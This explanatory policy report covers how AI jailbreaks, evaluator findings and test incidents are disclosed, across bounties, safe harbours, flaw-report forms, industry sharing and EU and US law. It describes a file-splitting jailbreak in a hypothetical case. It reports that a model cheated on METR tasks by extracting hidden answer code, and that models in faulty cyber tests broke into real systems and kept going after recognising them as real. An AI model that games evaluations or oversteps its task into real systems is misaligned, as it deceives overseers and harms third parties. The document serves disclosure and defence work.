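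The largest developers differ widely in how they handle reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report them. When they tried Google's reporting tools, they could flag a bad answer but could not describe the method that produced it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Both writers know the system as people who submit reports, and a company might describe the same exchanges differently.

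After the trouble over Fable 5, Anthropic set up a more open channel, an unpaid programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks that anyone can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for biological and chemical jailbreaks. They suspect that Anthropic started with cybersecurity more because of outside pressure than because of severity.

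British officials also favour adapting the older practice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute think bounty programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Unlike a red team, researchers who attack a released model uninvited do not have the developer's permission. In early 2024, the terms of service of most leading AI companies prohibited much of this work. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised.

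They proposed that companies voluntarily offer two "safe harbours", one legal and one technical. In the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. In the United States, it could otherwise sue them under laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would restore any suspended accounts after a transparent appeal. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for the agreed period.

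One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, which depends on what someone did, so a person who sold an attack would have broken the rules and lost the protection. Account suspensions are harder because the company has to act before it knows who is using the account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, but they acknowledge that a company might then accept only friendly partners. If the company relies on appeals instead, an honest researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for an answer.

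A company also can't waive criminal law. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, and only a government can protect a tester from prosecution. The US Department of Justice offered some protection of this kind in 2022 with a policy against charging people for good-faith security research.

Companies have only partly adopted the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained ambiguous. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that such protections still might not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels.

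### A standard form for reporting flaws

Researchers who feel safe reporting a flaw still need to know what to write and where to send it. Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a standard AI flaw report. The report would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and state how often the bad output appears. A new coordination centre would pass the report on to everyone affected, set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it. Majumdar and colleagues support this idea and describe how recipients could subscribe by topic, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models.

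In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and then built their own. Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The new form has six required fields and about two dozen optional ones. It produces a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it.

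Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released the tool described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* in July, as an early demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It is encouraging that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but doing so does not commit them to responding to reports.

Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, so their tool doesn't store reports, and the reporter decides where to send each one. The reports are still less protected than the tool, because every recipient has a copy. The suggested recipients can include incident databases as well as developers, and a researcher who sends all of them the same file, including a working attack, has come close to publishing it. Because a standard form makes it easy to reach everyone affected, it needs a rule about which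 parts of the report each recipient should get.

### A graded release scheme

The proposals can be combined into such a rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They also want an independent clearinghouse to notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and later to publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The scheme below adds vetted researchers and a harmless test that other developers can use to check whether they are affected. Universities or non-profits could approve the researchers, as in the 2024 safe-harbour proposal.

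| Recipient | What it receives | When | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected developer | Prompts, settings, success rate and the model's answers | At once | New variations that the finder is saving for the retest |
| Other developers | Indicators: the type of attack, the safeguard it defeats, its severity and a harmless test | Within days | The working attack, unless their model fails the test |
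| Vetted researchers | The method, with a harmless request in place of the dangerous one | After the fixes, or when the embargo ends | Dangerous prompts and answers |
| The public | Severity, number of models affected, time to fix and areas not tested | At the same time as researchers | Anything needed to reproduce the attack |

Suppose a tester discovers that a chatbot refuses a dangerous chemistry question but answers it when the question is split across several attached files. The filter checks each file separately and flags none of them. The case and the companies in it are invented.

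| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The tester reports the attack to developer A, with the prompts and answers in an encrypted file. It worked in 31 of 50 attempts. |
| 3 March | A reproduces it. The clearinghouse sends indicators to developers B, C, D and E, with a test that spreads a harmless banned phrase over several files. |
| 8 March | B's model fails the harmless test, so B receives the full attack. C and D pass. E does not reply. |
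| 12 April | A's new filter reads all the files together. The tester tries 100 new variations, and none works. |
| 30 May | The 90-day embargo ends, but B is not ready. The clearinghouse grants a single extension of 14 days. |
| 9 June | B's fix passes its retest. |
| 13 June | Vetted researchers receive the method. The public learns that a severe flaw affected two of the four developers that responded, and that the fixes took 42 and 93 days. |
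| 1 September | A's next checkpoint fails the regression test. A delays its release and repairs it. |

A's result in April is good, but even 100 failed attempts don't rule out an attack that works 3% of the time. The September failure is more urgent than the original one because researchers outside the company now know the method, and a new embargo would not change that.

Naming E in June would put pressure on a company that ignores reports, but it would also tell attackers which model to try. The clearinghouse could alert a government body first and name E later, or report only that one developer had failed to respond. Holding back everyone's findings until E responds would be worse, since any company could then delay a report by not replying.

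The scheme depends on indicators helping defenders more than attackers, which is doubtful in this example. "Spread the request over several files" describes nearly the whole attack, and a competent attacker who heard it could rebuild the attack in an afternoon. Sharing indicators is safer when the attack needs long experimentation. For simple attacks, the second row of the scheme should have a shorter list of recipients.

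Someone also has to rate the severity of each finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers now grade reports themselves, often by unpublished standards, and gain from understating the danger. Testers who want a bounty or public credit have a reason to exaggerate it. A clearinghouse with published criteria would be fairer than either, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the participating companies fund its bounties, which would give it a reason to please them. Anthropic has already published a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

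### Who approves an outside evaluator's report?

Evaluators who work under contract often need the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpt it has released from its contracts requires written approval before any publication and does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse.

In June 2026, METR opened its report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public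 information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The published text supports METR's account, since it includes findings that a publicist would probably have wanted to cut. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating also made the main result almost unusable. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success.

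In the same report, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour by the model and told METR about it. This judgement is harder to assess because it relied partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared in confidence, so OpenAI could have blocked the opposite conclusion. Nothing suggests that it would have, but readers' only assurance is an informal understanding.

METR's later agreement with Anthropic removed this weakness for its embedded team, because Anthropic gave up its veto and kept only a limited right to redact. Ordinary contracts could do something similar by listing the permitted grounds for objecting and letting the evaluator publish if the developer has not replied within, say, three weeks. The time limit matters because a warning published after the release may come too late to help the people who needed it.

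Evaluators can avoid the problem by paying for their own tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. It says it funds these evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Anyone may examine and cite the results. But Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI companies, so some of the firms it rates may be its customers. According to its announcement, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of cheating on one benchmark, between 0.7% and 9.5%. That may well be true, and the published data should help others check it.

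An evaluator that pays for its own tests still depends on the developer for access to confidential material. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version of the model without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to questions about OpenAI's internal practices. A company can refuse all of these to an evaluator that won't sign an agreement. Self-funded tests are therefore most useful for checking how released products behave and whether a developer's published figures are accurate.

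## How are findings shared in confidence, and what does the law require?

AI developers share their most sensitive findings with one another and with government testers under voluntary agreements, and they publish few of the terms. The law in the European Union and in California requires large developers to describe their testing and report some incidents, but does not require them to publish working attacks. In the summer of 2026, several rival developers needed the same warning about a faulty test, but most of these arrangements did not cover such a warning.

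### What the members of the Frontier Model Forum tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it has six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all members signed an agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that only members take part and that the agreement covers only major risks to national security and public safety. That narrow scope probably helps with competition law, since regulators may suspect collusion when rivals discuss unreleased products.

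By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum said its legal and technical arrangements kept the exchanges confidential, protected intellectual property and complied with competition law. It also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

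The comparison of flaw-reporting systems described earlier found little sign that rivals warn each other, but this is some evidence that they do. The Forum has not published the agreement, however, and its update gives no count of reports or example of a repair, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws the channel has helped to fix. xAI is not a member, so its users may stay exposed to an attack that the six members have already discussed. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

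Developers can also brief governments voluntarily. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives the example of a company that tells an agency about preliminary red-team findings, and argues that clearer legal protections would encourage this. This is plausible, because a company that expects a penalty for what it volunteers will probably wait until a law requires disclosure. If the protections are too broad, however, a company could shield an embarrassing finding from enforcement by reporting it early.

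### What government testers receive

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that all of this testing is voluntary.

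NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A specialist with clearance can therefore put classified information directly into a prompt, which was impossible when Anthropic and the nuclear agency built their filter. The developer's engineers may still need a declassified account of the result before they can fix the problem.

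The announcement does not specify how long evaluators may keep what they learn or who approves publication. Those terms have become more important as the centre's position has changed. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A developer that gives an unguarded model to technical staff at the Commerce Department has good reason to ask who else will see the results.

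*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August. A month later it still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping individual test questions secret would protect the tests, but it is harder to see why the rules for running them need the same protection.

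Britain has published more. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the British technology ministry DSIT, promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and exchanges of technical information about emerging risks. It lasts 36 months from the last signature and is not legally binding. It covers personal data but has no specific rule on trade secrets or on who may publish test results. Google DeepMind (2025) said the partnership includes access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, as well as joint publications. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft also agreed in 2026 to work with AISI on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

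These partnerships have led to fixes, as in the institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement, or skip a test, when the test would matter most. Anthropic, for example, chose not to give AISI its latest Claude model before release.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models and published the results. According to SQ Magazine, they tested for potential misuse, made-up answers and alignment failures before launching GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each company tested the other's models through the programming interface that customers use, with some of the surrounding safeguards relaxed.

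The arrangement needed little secrecy because the models were already public, and neither company had to show its rival the weights or an unfinished product. The exchange is good evidence that competitors can test each other's models and publish what they find, but it doesn't show that they would do the same with an unreleased checkpoint. Relations were also tense. Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service, and a company can end this kind of test by withdrawing the tester's access.

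### The faulty tests at Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 employees, tests models for several leading developers. In a typical exercise, it asks a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. For one scenario, Irregular invented a target company without realising that its name matched a real internet domain. The test machines also had internet access, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been led to believe otherwise. Some models left the simulation and attacked the real site.

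Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in four runs of this scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

The sequence of warnings below comes from Anthropic's account, the one by OpenAI (2026), and press reports on Google and Meta.

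| Date in 2026 | Who did what |
|---|---|
| April and May | Claude and Gemini models break into real systems during Irregular's tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate attack on Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own cyber tests and stops running new ones |
| 24 July | Anthropic has found all three of its incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it cannot reach |
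| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident involving its models |
| End of July | Irregular tells Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account and encourages other developers to check their tests |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta has disclosed a similar breach |
| Later in August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms three breaches after questions from The Wall Street Journal |

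When Meta heard is less certain. Irregular said only that it notified "all relevant labs" in late July, according to Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*.

None of these accounts shows that confidentiality delayed the discovery. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July, so clients could not have warned each other about it before then. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the incidents were detected late because they were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and usually after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of suspicious activity, because the models were supposed to be attacking something.

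Once someone had noticed the problem, sharing the finding became valuable. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another client with 10,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of finding no incidents, and might wrongly conclude that its tests had been safe. (The rate in Irregular's own tests may have been higher, since Anthropic's review covered its cyber evaluations generally.) That client would learn more from an evaluator's warning than from its own clean records. Irregular gave OpenAI such a warning just two days after hearing from Anthropic.

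Confidentiality affected when the public learned about the incidents. Irregular delayed its report until its clients had made their own statements. Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reports that Google told the victims and federal authorities but saw no need for public disclosure, because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped after recognising each real company. Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty invites people to attack it, and these three companies had not.

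Irregular and its clients also describe the fault differently. Irregular says that the public disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single scenario, and a spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. But Anthropic's three incidents each arose in a different scenario. In one of the other two scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. The clients had the scenario with the unlucky company name in common, but the open internet connection affected other scenarios too. A developer that searched its records only for that name would have missed Anthropic's other two incidents.

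The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects to treating several incidents as one because they share a cause. He also criticises the postmortem for omitting dates and not naming the people responsible for the repairs. These omissions matter to other evaluators, who need to know what to look for in their own systems. Client confidentiality doesn't explain every omission, since Irregular could have given the total number of incidents without naming any clients.

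In a separate incident the same week, AISI deliberately gave models internet access during a cyber test but did not tell them clearly how they could use it. It detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the activity within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI says two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's model. In one of those two, the OpenAI model reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view. OpenAI could not have explained that event from its own model's transcript alone. An evaluator with several clients can see such connections, but it needs permission to tell one client about another's model.

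Irregular now wants developers and evaluators to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. That would help more than improvising during an emergency, when each company's lawyers have to decide what it can release. The Forum could host such an agreement, since all four affected developers belong to it. However, Irregular isn't a member, and the Forum's current agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous abilities in models, which don't clearly include a badly configured test network.

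### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing. These developers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

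Article 78 of the Act then restricts what the recipients may do with the information. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the integrity of investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules give developers a reason to be frank with regulators, but do not give them a general right to withhold test results.

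A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. That chapter requires developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as do their own tests. A developer can skip the independent evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the code's assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable.

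Under the code, developers also promise to give a suitable number of outside researchers free access to a model after release, including to versions with few safeguards. Developers can't train on the researchers' prompts or the model's answers without permission. Red teams need the same protection for attacks they withhold. Developers also promise not to retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. This limit is much better for researchers than a contract that lets a developer refuse indefinitely. But the code allows a longer delay when publication would seriously increase the risk, so developers and researchers who disagree about a finding's severity may also disagree about when it can be published.

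### What the American states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require the company to use outside evaluators, so one that used none can comply by saying so.

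SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the type of redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. METR and Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain redactions, but under SB 53 the company writes the explanation.

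The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. These summaries cover a stage of development that public reports often miss. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests.

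The incidents at Irregular probably fell outside that duty. SB 53 counts theft of weights or loss of control as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase such a risk. The affected organisations lost credentials and data, but nobody has reported an injury, and the models were mostly following mistaken instructions. California can therefore require a company to report how it tests while leaving it free to say nothing about a test that broke into someone else's computers. (Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may still apply.)

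Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act closely into line with California's law. Its main provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Among other state measures, Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, and California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it easier to identify auditors, but it can't establish whether an auditor saw enough of the model. For that, an audit rule also has to specify what the developer must show, who receives the full report and what the auditor can say if the developer refuses to show it.

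The table compares the main rules on disclosure and redaction. It includes the White House accord because companies may point to it as an alternative to legislation.

| Rule | What regulators receive | What the public receives | What developers may remove from public versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Safety framework; report on each model, with available external evaluations; serious incidents | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
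| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework; report on each new model, including the role of third-party evaluators | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects. The company must give reasons |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Framework and model reports similar to California's | Grounds similar to California's |
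| White House accord | Nothing that the law can enforce | Nothing that the law can enforce | No legal standard |

According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord calls for an external auditor, which SB 53 doesn't require. But California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating SB 53, while a company that ignores the accord risks only its reputation and the government's displeasure.

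### NIST's advice on red-teaming and misuse

NIST's guidance is also voluntary but more specific about how to test. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) distinguishes red-teaming by members of the public, by experts, by a mix of both, and by people and AI systems working together. It warns that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise, and recommends analysing them further before an organisation bases decisions on them.

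*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which NIST released as a second draft in January 2025, deals more directly with secrecy. It recommends that developers protect models from theft, estimate what malicious users could do with them, and test safeguards before release. It also recommends safe harbours for outside safety researchers. NIST cannot make companies follow these recommendations, but a customer can make them binding by including them in a contract.

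### What protects a tester who acts in good faith?

Testers the developer invites get most of their legal protection from their contract. Uninvited testers have much less protection, because the Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research does not stop a company from suing them, and the voluntary safe harbours discussed earlier bind only the companies that offer them.

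In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt research into the trustworthiness of generative AI from the ban on bypassing technical locks. They concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban. Copyright law can't stop a company from closing researchers' accounts. The European code's promise against retaliation addresses this problem more directly, but it binds only developers that have accepted the code and protects only researchers who meet its conditions.

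Under SB 53, a developer can't use a contract to stop employees responsible for managing critical risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. This protection does not cover outside contractors, so an embedded assessor may have weaker legal protection than an employee who reports the same problem.

Legal protection for tests that could produce illegal images has to come from a government. In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorised organisations to check whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material.
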